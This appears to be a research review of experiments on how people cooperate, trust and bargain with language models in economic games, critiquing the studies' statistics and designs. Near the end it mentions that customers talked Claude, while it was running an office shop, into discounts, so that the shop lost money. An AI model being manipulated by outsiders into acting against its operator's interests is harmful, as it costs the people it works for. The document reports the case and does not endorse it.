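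Participants cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed person, 47.7% with the openly described language model and 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program. The gap of about six percentage points between the person and the language model is close to the seven-point gap in Dvorak and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, although the two experiments differ greatly in design.

With 30 participants, however, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The 4,500 rounds are not independent observations, because each person's choices are related to one another. From the published estimates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from under one point to about 12. The p-values for the two comparisons with the supposed person are 0.026 and 0.029, and a simple correction for making three comparisons would raise both above 0.05. The experiment therefore provides modest support for a penalty.

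Splitting such a small sample by gender is even riskier. The 15 men cooperated 58% of the time with the supposed person, 51% with the language model and 42% with the supposed rule-based program. The 15 women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based program than with the language model. These differences are statistically significant, but confirming them would take a much larger experiment.

Repeated rounds also complicate the comparison. GPT-4 Turbo received each of the participant's choices and could respond to them, so a person who defected early because of the label might have led the model to defect, and then defected more in response. The measured gap includes any additional defection that arose this way.

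In interviews, many participants said they expected a human opponent to want a lasting arrangement that benefited both sides. They defected early against the supposed rule-based program to see how it would react. One participant pointed out that it "cannot actually obtain money". Some were more careful with the language model because they thought it was learning from them and might come to see them as untrustworthy. 83% condemned betrayal by the language model more than betrayal by the rule-based program.

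### Machines before language models

There is much more evidence from experiments with older machines, though it is less directly relevant. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, that compared people's responses to machine and human partners. In each study, the two partners had to behave and perform alike, but they could differ in voice and appearance.

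None of the 146 studies used a language model. The machines in them were mostly rule-based programs, older learning systems, and robots or characters that a hidden person controlled. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found studies of generative AI, which includes language models, but none met their criteria.

The meta-analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

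g = (average with a machine − average with a person) / standard deviation.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative values mean a weaker response to machines.

| Response | g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as giving money away | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
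| Strategic behaviour in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust, such as relying on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

People were clearly less generous to machines, but they did not behave significantly differently in strategic games or when they had to rely on the partner. This may be because people care less about a machine's interests, which would matter most in the dictator game, where concern for the recipient is the main reason to give anything. Players in a strategic game also have to consider their own payoff and the partner's likely move, and these considerations may be much the same whether the partner is a person or a machine.

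Zhou and colleagues' result for strategic behaviour is compatible with a small fall in cooperation. The seven-point fall in the Prisoner's Dilemma in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment is about 0.14 standard deviations, which lies inside the interval Zhou and colleagues report. An effect of that size would be barely visible in many small studies. The fall in the trust game, about 0.26 standard deviations, is harder to reconcile with the older evidence because it lies outside the interval for behavioural trust. But findings on trust varied considerably between studies, so a single experiment could well differ from the average.

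### Why people cooperate less

The machine penalty has three main explanations. People may care less about what a machine earns, expect it to put up with exploitation, or have different beliefs about how it will play. Dvorak and colleagues could not determine which of these caused the penalty, but they suggest a general lack of trust as the most natural candidate. Their questionnaire results fit more than one explanation. Participants considered AI less trustworthy and cooperative than people, but they also said they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person.

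The coordination game separates the explanations better than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. Both players always earn the same amount, so neither can gain by exploiting the other, and even a player who doesn't care about the partner has reason to coordinate. The share choosing Earth therefore probably fell from 69% to 60% because players were unsure what ChatGPT would pick.

Receivers in the trust game returned less when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions, apparently because they felt less obliged to it than to a person. Beliefs about the partner's next move cannot explain the difference, because receivers decided what to return on the assumption that the points had already arrived. Indifference to a machine's earnings is not a complete explanation either, because any points they returned would have gone to a person in both cases. People also did not seem to be punishing their partners for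 using ChatGPT, since their prosocial behaviour was about the same whether the partner had chosen to delegate or ChatGPT had taken over at random.

The most informative evidence on the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from asking participants what they expect their partner to do. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that did this with an artificial partner playing on behalf of a person. The abstract describes the partner as an "artificial agent" but does not identify it as a language model, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. In repeated games, people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent than with other people. They were also more likely to take advantage of it by defecting when they expected it to cooperate, which pessimism about the partner cannot explain.

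In games played only once, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between human and machine partners. If people cooperated less because they didn't care how the machine fared, they should do so in a single game as well. A gap that appears only with repetition fits better with the idea that people expect a machine to keep cooperating after a betrayal. But a small gap in a single game is easy to miss. An experiment with separate groups needs about 800 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 56% to 49%. Dvorak and colleagues had a much larger sample and did find a gap in games without repetition.

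Earlier research also suggests that people exploit AI partners. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments with AI partners that were not language models. Participants trusted these partners but cooperated with them less than with people.

Guilt may be part of the reason, and it seems to vary between cultures. In experiments in Japan and the United States, the American participants took advantage of cooperative machines significantly more often than the Japanese participants did, according to *Philosophy*, a summary by the University of Munich (LMU). The researchers suggest that people in the West feel remorse after exploiting another person but not a machine, while people in Japan feel equally guilty in both cases.

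## What changes when people and models can talk before they play?

People cooperate with a language model much more often if they can talk with it first. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Anwar and Georgalos found that one short chat raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, after which people cooperated with the model at least as often as with another person. In one-shot games, where each partner is new and nobody can retaliate, the effect of talking depends more on how the model behaves. Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated about as much with a "fair" model as with a person, but much less with a model that kept every promise.

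The messages in both experiments were cheap talk, meaning that they did not bind the players. Cheap talk had already doubled mutual cooperation between people and S# in the games run by Crandall and colleagues. S# could send only phrases from a fixed menu, but a language model can propose a plan in its own words, explain it and answer questions.

### A repeated game with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos have issued two versions of *Playing Against the Machine*, in March and October 2026, with different conclusions. In the October version, 234 people each played seven repeated games under one of four conditions. Some played GPT-5.2 without chat, some chatted with it once at the start of each game, and some chatted with it before every round. The rest played another person and chatted before every round. Participants knew when their partner was an AI. The model kept no memory from one game to the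 next.

In each round, both players earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average.

The chance of another round gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the partner plays "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating with this partner can expect

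30 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.8² × 30 + … = 30/0.2 = 150 points.

A player who defects at once gets 37 points and then 17 in every later round:

37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 37 + 68 = 105 points.

Cooperation is therefore worth 45 points more. For any continuation probability δ, it pays if

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.35. The experiment's 0.8 is well above this threshold.

Cooperation is still risky, because the partner might defect from the start. Against such a partner, grim trigger earns 68 points and constant defection earns 85. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger and 1 − p the probability that it always defects, then grim trigger is the better choice when

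150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p),

or p > 17/62, about 0.27. Talking doesn't change any of the payoffs, but it can make a player more confident that the partner will cooperate.

The table shows how often participants cooperated, as calculated from the published regression estimates.

| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 58% | 55% |
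| GPT-5.2, one chat per game | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Person, chat every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

One chat per game produced almost all the benefit of talking. Chatting before every round raised cooperation by only another 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this is because there was little left to discuss. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game and rarely defected first, so when cooperation broke down, the person had usually ended it.

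With chat in every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (p = 0.051). In the last three games, the gap shrank to 3.0 points and was far from significant (p = 0.56). That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 7 points in the person's favour to 13 in the model's. In games without conversation, people cooperated six or seven points less with machines, and an effect of that size would just fall within this interval.

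This is also not a clean test of the machine penalty, because GPT-5.2 cooperated more dependably than the average participant. People may have been just as reluctant to cooperate with a machine as in other experiments, but the model's reliability may have made up for it. The first-round figures are somewhat more informative, because participants had not yet seen their partner move in that game. They also favour GPT-5.2, though most participants had already learned from earlier games how such partners tend to play.

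An experiment by Anwar and Georgalos suggests that people who can talk with GPT-5.2 cooperate with it about as much as with each other. They conclude that communication removes the machine penalty, but the experiment gives little reason to think there was a penalty without chat, because it included no pairs of people who played without it. They point out that participants in the no-chat condition often defected against a model that had opened by cooperating. This does look like exploitation, but people might have defected just as often against an equally cooperative person.

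### How a human control group changed the conclusion

The March version was less favourable to the model. Its 126 participants all chatted with GPT-5.2, either once per game or before every round. Anwar and Georgalos compared them with 108 people from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in which people played one another for the same basic payoffs.

In the last three games, pairs of people in the borrowed data cooperated 94% of the time with one chat and 99% with chat in every round. Participants playing GPT-5.2 cooperated 83% and 82% of the time, respectively. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI but "don't trust it the way they trust other humans".

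For the October version, the researchers ran their own pairs of people. With chat in every round, these pairs cooperated only 80% of the time in the last three games, compared with 99% for the human pairs in the March version. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 hardly differed between the versions, at 81% and 83% overall in March and 84% and 85% in October. Most of the apparent shortfall in trust in the March version therefore reflected a difference between the two sets of human pairs.

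It is unclear why the borrowed pairs cooperated so much more. The October version explains that the games were not identical. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, a player's choice was misreported to the partner one time in ten, which lowers the average reward for mutual cooperation from 30 points to 27 and raises the critical value of p from 0.27 to 0.40. These errors should have made cooperation harder, so they cannot explain the higher rate. Differences between the participants or the laboratories are more likely reasons. The October comparison is also imperfect, because the laboratory and the time allowed for chat differed between some conditions.

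The errors may also help explain another of the paper's findings. In the borrowed data, chatting every round raised cooperation by about 11 points over a single chat, but with GPT-5.2 it made no difference. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the contrast to the model's steady cooperation. But people whose choices sometimes come through wrongly have more to clear up during a game, because an error looks like a betrayal. Chatting every round might therefore help human pairs less if every choice came through correctly. A group of human pairs with a single chat per game would settle this, but the October version does not have one.

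The new control group also weakened a claim about the tone of the conversations. In March, people appeared to send fewer emotional and social messages to the AI than to other people. In October, 19% of people's turns in the every-round chats with GPT-5.2 had social content, compared with 9% in chats between people, although the difference was not statistically significant. The method of classifying messages had also changed, from two language models in March to a program in October that applied written rules the researchers had checked against human coding.

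### Rules, promises and threats

Two people can cooperate equally often while following different rules. One might cooperate whatever happens, while the other stands ready to punish. To estimate how common each rule was, Anwar and Georgalos assumed that every participant followed one rule from a short list, with occasional slips. If a participant's choices match rule k in m rounds and depart from it in n rounds, and slips have probability ε, the probability of those choices under that rule is

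(1 − ε)^m ε^n.

The method then finds the share of participants following each rule that makes everyone's choices most likely.

In the October version, an estimated 56% of people who had one chat per game with GPT-5.2 used grim trigger. Among those who chatted with it every round, unconditional cooperation was the most common rule. Between people, the most common rule was tit-for-tat, which starts with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move, at about 40%. The March version reported nearly the opposite for every-round chat. In the last three games, 71% of the borrowed participants seemed to cooperate unconditionally with other people, while no single rule stood out among people playing GPT-5.2.

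These estimates are fragile because chat made defections uncommon. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation differ only in how they respond to a defection, so they produce the same choices if neither player ever defects. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that this limits how well they can tell conditional from unconditional cooperation.

GPT-5.2 stated a rule for the whole game in 98% of its opening chats, usually that it would cooperate as long as the other player did, while people stated one in 21% of theirs. When players could chat in every round, the figure for people fell to 3%, probably because they could decide what to do as they went along. When people played each other, their messages were even shorter, and none threatened punishment.

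According to the October version, players almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. In the every-round chats, players who had said they would cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 98% of the cases where the partner cooperated. Players who threatened punishment after a partner had defected then defected in 50% of 108 cases.

Both figures reflect GPT-5.2's behavior more than people's. In those chats, the model threatened punishment in 64% of its turns, and people did so in under 2% of theirs. The model offered conditional cooperation in 60% of its turns, and people in about 1%. Anwar and Georgalos take the results as evidence that people feel bound by promises made to a machine, but people made too few such promises to show this. People playing GPT-5.2 with chat every round stated an identifiable rule only 26 times and followed it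 22 times.

The evidence on promises between people is better. Players cooperated 85% of the time after telling a human partner that they would, compared with 78% when they had made no promise. GPT-5.2 did what it said more reliably than people did, as S# had in the 2018 experiments.

### Talking when there is no next round

In a repeated game, even selfish players can have a reason to keep an agreement to cooperate, because breaking it puts cooperation in later rounds at risk. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so a selfish player should defect whatever the other player has promised. If talking still raises cooperation, it must work some other way, such as through guilt or a sense of what is expected.

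In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication raises cooperation with language models in one-shot games. People also cooperated more with a model after interacting with other people. The effect of communication does not show that people treat models and humans alike, because talking also raises cooperation between people. To find out whether talking closes the gap between cooperation with humans and with models, researchers have to compare both kinds of partner in games with conversation.

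*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment with 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with chat. Each round was a one-shot game, because the researchers assigned a new partner every time and told participants so. Participants could learn what a type of partner was like, but they couldn't punish or reward anyone they had already met.

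Before each choice, each player sent two messages to the other. If both cooperated, each received 70 points, and if both defected, each received 40. If only one defected, the defector received 80 and the cooperator 10. A player therefore earned 10 points more by defecting than by cooperating if the other player cooperated, and 30 more if the other defected.

The machine partners were copies of GPT-4, each given one of three personas. The cooperative persona aimed to maximise both players' payoffs, and the selfish persona aimed to maximise only its own. The fair persona also aimed to maximise its own payoff, but it cared about fairness and the other player, though less than about itself. None of the prompts included instructions to cooperate, defect, or keep or break a promise.

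The researchers told half of the participants whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". They told the other half only that a partner might be either. With four types of partner, this made eight groups of 144. The table covers the participants who knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

| Partner | Games with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the participant broke | Agreements the model broke | Participants' cooperation compared with human pairs |
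|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Fair model | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 points lower |
| Cooperative model | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 16.9 points lower |
| Selfish model | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 26.5 points lower |

Participants agreed to cooperate and then did so in roughly 41% of games with people, 38% with fair models, 26% with cooperative models and 17% with selfish models. These estimates come from multiplying the share of games with an agreement by the share of agreements kept. They are far below the levels in the repeated game with GPT-5.2, where players had a continuing relationship to protect.

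Cooperation was 3.8 points lower with fair models than with people, with a 95% interval from 13 points lower to 5 points higher. Wang and colleagues base the conclusion in the title of their published article, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, on the fact that this difference is not statistically significant. But the data can't rule out a penalty as large as the seven points that Dvorak and colleagues found without conversation.

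The totals were also similar because two differences offset each other. Participants reached agreements more often with fair models than with people, but they broke a significantly larger share of their agreements with the models. The fair models kept about 90% of their agreements, while people playing people kept 55%. If participants had held people and machines to the same standard, they might have cooperated more with such reliable partners than with people. Some reluctance to cooperate with machines probably remained, and the models' skill at reaching agreements compensated for it.

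Every participant also played ten rounds without chat, half of them before the chat rounds and half afterwards. Wang and colleagues don't report those rounds in this paper because they treat them as part of a larger study. The published results therefore show how people respond to three kinds of model they can chat with, but not how much the chat itself affected those responses.

### Why constant kindness did worse than fairness

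The cooperative models never broke an agreement, but participants broke more than two-thirds of theirs. Distrust can't be the reason, because participants rated the cooperative models' trustworthiness at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair models and −0.6 for people. Many participants evidently trusted the cooperative models and took advantage of them, as people did with the AI partners in Deroy's account of earlier experiments.

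Financial incentives don't explain why players treated the fair model better. Defecting after an agreement gains a player 10 points against a partner that always keeps its word, and about 12 on average against one that breaks 9.6% of its agreements. The gain is larger in the second case because defecting also protects the player when the partner defects. A player interested only in money would therefore have had slightly more reason to defect against the fair model.

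Wang and colleagues offer a social explanation. People often practise strong reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing from those who don't, even when this leaves them worse off. Sometimes holding back makes a model resemble a person with interests of their own, rather than a tool that gives unconditionally. Experts who read the fair models' reasoning judged that the models broke promises mainly to avoid risk or unequal payoffs, not to exploit the other player.

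The questionnaire answers fit this account. Participants who had played the fair model gave the highest estimates of how often others in their group cooperated, while those who had played the cooperative model were divided. These estimates predicted a participant's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. But they are weak evidence about causes, because participants gave them after playing, and people who have just defected may assume others did the same. Participants also thought the cooperative model was less intelligent than the fair one, and they cooperated more with models they considered intelligent.

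Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three personas and found that human cooperation peaked where models broke a small share of their agreements. This does not show that a model would gain cooperation by occasionally breaking a promise, because the study did not vary promise-breaking by itself. The models that never broke a promise were mostly cooperative, and those that often did were selfish, so the curve largely reflects differences between the personas. The fair persona also wrote different messages and reached more agreements. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to keep the messages the same and change only how often the model defects.

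Another weakness of the comparison between fairness and kindness is that the researchers did not randomly assign students to partner types. Among participants who knew what their partner was, those paired with fair models were in Xi'an, while those paired with people, cooperative models or selfish models were in Kunming. The average age was 25 in one of the two fair-model sessions and 20 to 22 in the Kunming sessions. Differences between the groups of students could explain some of the gap.

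Fair models had a much smaller advantage among participants who were not told what their partner was. These participants cooperated 4 points more with fair models than with cooperative ones, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the two groups were again in different cities. Compared with human pairs, cooperation was 2 points lower with fair models, 6 points lower with cooperative ones and 13 points lower with selfish ones. Only the difference for selfish models is significant in a test that allows for multiple comparisons, although the difference for cooperative models is also significant in a simpler test. The evidence that people cooperate less with selfish models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cooperate more with fair models than with cooperative ones.

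GPT-4 was the only language model that people played in the experiment. To test other models, Wang and colleagues gave the same personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and had copies of each model play one another. Even with the fair persona, every model sometimes broke its agreements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often and GPT-4 least. If people's willingness to cooperate depends on how often a partner breaks its word, the same persona could work well with one model and badly with another. Simulations without people can't show how many broken agreements people would tolerate.

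## How do people fare when they bargain with a language model?

People seem to do about as well when they bargain with a language model as when they bargain with each other, and slightly better if they make the first offer. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people earned an average of 46.5 points a round against GPT-5.4 and 44.7 against one another. But GPT-5.4 had only the rules of the game, and nobody could talk to it. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, customers could argue about prices in writing. They talked Claude into discounts, and the shop lost money.

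Bargaining is a mixed-motive game because both sides gain from a deal but each wants the larger share. Some companies already automate it. Fu and colleagues note that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, the fashion retailer ASOS has a bot that haggles with customers, and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has a language model that bargains with buyers. The machines' gains in these deals go to a firm or a person, but in a laboratory the machine's points may benefit nobody. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether people bargain differently when the machine has a human beneficiary.

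### An offer, a counteroffer and a last offer

The 78 participants, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory at the University of Osaka in March 2026. Each of the three conditions had 26 people. In the first, people bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay. In the third, GPT-5.4's points could determine how much another participant earned.

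Everyone played ten rounds, with a new partner and a randomly chosen role each time. In each round, two players had 100 points to divide. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a last offer. If the second player refused that, both got nothing. One randomly chosen round counted for payment, at 40 yen a point.

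Delay reduced the value of both players' shares, especially the second player's. With each new stage, a given share fell to 0.6 of its value at the previous stage for the first player and 0.4 for the second. An even split was therefore worth 50 points to each player at stage 1, but 30 and 20 at stage 2, and 18 and 8 at stage 3.

To find out what two purely selfish players would do, one starts at the end. At stage 3, the second player gets nothing by refusing and so will accept next to nothing. The first player can keep all 100 points, which are worth

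100 × 0.6² = 36.

At stage 2, the first player will therefore refuse any counteroffer worth less than 36. A share of x points is worth 0.6x at that stage, so the second player has to offer

x = 36/0.6 = 60.

That leaves the second player with 40 points, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. The first player therefore needs to offer only 16 points at stage 1 and can keep 84. Two selfish players who understood this would agree immediately.

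### What people offered and accepted

Most pairs did agree at once, but on very different terms. Only two of people's 390 opening offers were as low as 16. The table shows the main results. An offer counts as unfair if it gave the responder fewer than 50 points.

| | Partner is a person | Partner is GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
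| Equal splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Unfair opening offers that people accepted | 87 of 102 (85.3%) | 111 of 129 (86.0%) | 123 of 126 (97.6%) |
| Rounds with agreement at stage 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Rounds with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| People's average earnings when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

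People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered another person. Fu and colleagues estimated the difference at 3.8 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 7), after adjusting for the round and participants' characteristics. The gap is similar to the one in Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game. Offers also fell by about a point per round in the Osaka experiment, apparently because first players learned how strong their position was.

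GPT-5.4 was much more predictable than the people, opening with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. Refusing 40 can never leave the second player better off, because even winning all 100 points at stage 2 is worth only 0.4 × 100 = 40. People still refused some of these offers. In the condition without a beneficiary, all 18 refusals by people were followed by counteroffers that, even if accepted, would have left the person worse off than taking the original offer.

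First players earned about five points more against GPT-5.4 than against a person, partly because they offered less and partly because a refusal did them less harm. Of the 15 rounds in which a person refused another person's opening offer, 11 ended without agreement. When GPT-5.4 refused, its counteroffer averaged 58 or 59 points, worth about 35 to the first player.

Fu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's counteroffers as more generous than people's, which averaged 27 points when made to a person and 19 when made to GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4's counteroffers were also close to the 60 points that a selfish player would offer at that stage. Its mistake was to refuse an opening offer at stage 1 and then propose terms that were worse for itself at stage 2, which it did in 40 of 41 cases. A player who expects to give up about 60 points at stage 2 should accept anything above 16 points at stage 1.

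As second players, people did about equally well against either kind of partner. They did significantly worse against GPT-5.4 in one of the paper's statistical tests, but the average difference was only 1.3 points. In a regression that allows for repeated choices by the same person, the difference was 0.6 points and far from significant.

Fu and colleagues expected people to reach agreement sooner with each other than with GPT-5.4, but people did not. People and GPT-5.4 agreed earlier when the model had a beneficiary than when it had none (p = 0.044), which reflects the higher rate at which people accepted its opening offers. People accepted 127 of these offers when GPT-5.4 had a beneficiary and 112 when it had none, while GPT-5.4 accepted 109 and 110 of theirs.

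### Why a beneficiary affected acceptances but not offers

People were more willing to accept unfair offers from GPT-5.4 when it had a human beneficiary, but they did not offer it more. Both findings are uncertain. There were 3 refusals with a beneficiary and 18 without, and since each person responded to about five opening offers, a few people could account for many of the 18. A simple test gives p < 0.001, but the regression that allows for repeated choices by the same person implies a p-value of about 0.02. The estimated effect of a beneficiary on offers is close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +3.5 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to close most of the 3.8-point gap between offers to people and offers to GPT-5.4.

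Fu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the first player's advantage. First players have to consider what the other side will accept as well as what is fair, and concern for a beneficiary may be too weak to outweigh these strategic considerations. Second players lack that advantage and can only accept or refuse. Refusing directly costs somebody else money, so second players give the beneficiary more weight.

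This explanation may be right, but the experiment does not test it. Fu and colleagues measure the first player's advantage by their share of the final earnings, which was 57.5% between people, 62.4% against GPT-5.4 and 61.5% when GPT-5.4 had a beneficiary. That share depends on how much first players chose to offer, so it can't independently explain their offers. The discount factors, which make the first player's position strong in theory, were the same in all three conditions. To test the explanation, researchers would have to vary them and see whether weaker first players respond to a beneficiary. Fu and colleagues list using only one pair of discount factors as a limitation.

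A simpler explanation is that the first player has to give up points to help the beneficiary, while a second player who has been offered 40 points earns the most by accepting. The only reason to refuse is to punish the offer or to avoid an unequal result, so even a slight concern for the beneficiary might be enough to make the second player accept.

The researchers' description of the payment rule may also have mattered. They told participants that their pay had a 50% chance of depending on an AI agent's earnings instead of their own. To avoid hinting at how people should behave, they did not say outright that GPT-5.4's points could go to another participant. Participants had to work out that the rule applied to everyone, and that their own partner's points might therefore determine someone else's pay. Most understood the rule, but many said it had little influence on their decisions. Anyone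 who wrongly thought their own partner's points might come back to them had a selfish reason to accept.

The rule also halved the chance that a participant's own result would count, which halved the expected cost of being generous or refusing an offer. That should have encouraged higher offers and more refusals, but Fu and colleagues found fewer refusals.

Other experiments suggest that, in some games, people can be more generous to a machine when a person receives its earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025) had people choose whether to share money with a partner who could not refuse. About 30% shared with a person, 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and 13% with a machine that kept its own earnings. When participants had no information about who would benefit, 14% shared. These results fit Fu and colleagues' explanation,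 because people who need not worry about a refusal can act on their concern for the beneficiary. They fit equally well with the idea that a beneficiary makes a difference only when it is obvious that there is one.

Dvorak and colleagues' ultimatum game fits the second idea less well, because participants knew that a person would receive ChatGPT's share and still offered it less than they offered human players. They were also no more willing to accept low offers from ChatGPT than from a person, whereas people in Osaka accepted more unfair offers from GPT-5.4 when it had a beneficiary than from other people.

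### Do people punish an AI for an unfair offer?

Results differ between experiments. Fu and colleagues found that, over all ten rounds, people accepted about 85% of unfair opening offers from other people and 86% of those from GPT-5.4 when it had no beneficiary. In the last five rounds, however, they were significantly less willing to accept unfair offers from people than from the model.

Fu and colleagues suggest that participants increasingly saw a person's low offer as deliberate, but blamed GPT-5.4 less for making one. Participants also reported feeling less angry, disappointed and inclined to retaliate when they bargained with GPT-5.4. But participants may simply have learned that GPT-5.4 would offer 40 points whatever they did. Refusing a person's offer might shame them into offering the next partner more, whereas GPT-5.4 started every round with no memory of the last.

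Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found the opposite in a 21-round ultimatum game, reported in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*. When offers gave participants the smaller share, they were more likely to reject them, and were more upset by them, if they came from an AI rather than a person. When offers gave participants the larger share, they rejected a person's offer more often than an AI's. The abstract refers to "social AI entities" and does not identify the AI as a language model, so the experiment may be weak evidence of how people treat GPT or Claude in particular.

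In a one-shot game, people were more likely to accept a low offer if they thought it came from an AI. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 626 people were each offered 10 cents out of a dollar. Of those who thought the offer came from a "recently developed AI", 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from another person. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 19 percentage points. The researchers had fixed the offer in advance and no model took part, so the experiment measures only the effect of the label.

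Participants in that experiment believed that an AI decides by reason and a person more by feeling, and those who thought their partner decided by reason were more likely to accept. The paper's explanation is that people become more calculating when they think their opponent is calculating. But participants stated their beliefs after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choice. Another possible explanation is that people see no point in punishing a machine that meant no harm. According to the paper, the same belief could have the opposite effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where someone who expects a calculating partner to defect has less reason to cooperate.

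Repetition might explain why the two ultimatum games disagree. Rejecting an AI's offer in a single round only denies it the money, but over 21 rounds a participant might hope that it will learn to offer more. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* cites earlier work in which people tried to train an AI to be fair over many rounds. The offers also differed in size. Ten cents out of a dollar is very low by the usual standards of the ultimatum game, while GPT-5.4's 40 points out of 100 were more than the second player could hope to gain by refusing.

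Fu and colleagues cite an experiment from 2022, before ChatGPT, in which many responders chose to bargain with a human opponent rather than an autonomous AI, even though that choice cost them money.

### Bargaining over prices and contracts

In Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a bot* (2026), people playing retailers bargained with language models playing suppliers over both the wholesale price and the quantity. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the outcomes in most conditions resembled established results for pairs of people. The models did better in one situation, obtaining higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the joint profit. In that situation, the two sides could only exchange structured offers, and the retailer carried the inventory risk, meaning that it had to order before knowing how much customers would buy and bore the loss on anything left unsold.

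This result suggests that people may be at a disadvantage when the calculations are hard and there is no conversation. A retailer facing uncertain demand has to weigh the price against the chance of unsold stock, which a model can do quickly. Free conversation may let people argue about risk or appeal to fairness. But the condition combines hard calculations with a lack of conversation, and either might matter less without the other. The comparison with "established" results also calls for some caution, because Anwar and Georgalos reached a different conclusion about trust in GPT-5.2 once they replaced borrowed data on human pairs with their own.

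When a chatbot can argue, its instructions considerably affect who gains. *Brave New Procurement Deals* reports three experiments in which people played suppliers and a customised version of ChatGPT played the buyer. Two used business undergraduates in a laboratory, and the third used professional negotiators online. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner, when the researchers had it negotiate competitively. When it negotiated collaboratively, suppliers trusted it more, were happier with the outcome and were more willing to deal with it again. A firm that expects to need the same supplier again might therefore later lose some of what it gains from a competitive chatbot.

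These experiments compare two styles of chatbot, so they don't show whether the suppliers would have done better against a human buyer. A tough human negotiator might win the same discount and cause the same resentment. To separate the effect of the style from the effect of bargaining with a machine, researchers would need to compare human and AI negotiators who behave alike.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting a model's warmth and dominance at chosen levels, keeping them steady throughout a negotiation, and varying whether the other side is a person or an AI. Some theories of negotiation recommend being both very warm and very dominant, which people find hard but a model can sustain. The paper reports no new experiment. Vaccaro and Curhan say the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI negotiator as they would to a person,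 and the studies of unfair offers are mixed on this too.

### A shop run by Claude

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, the model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, the trial lasted a month, and Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, an AI safety company. The model, nicknamed Claudius, dealt with customers over Slack.

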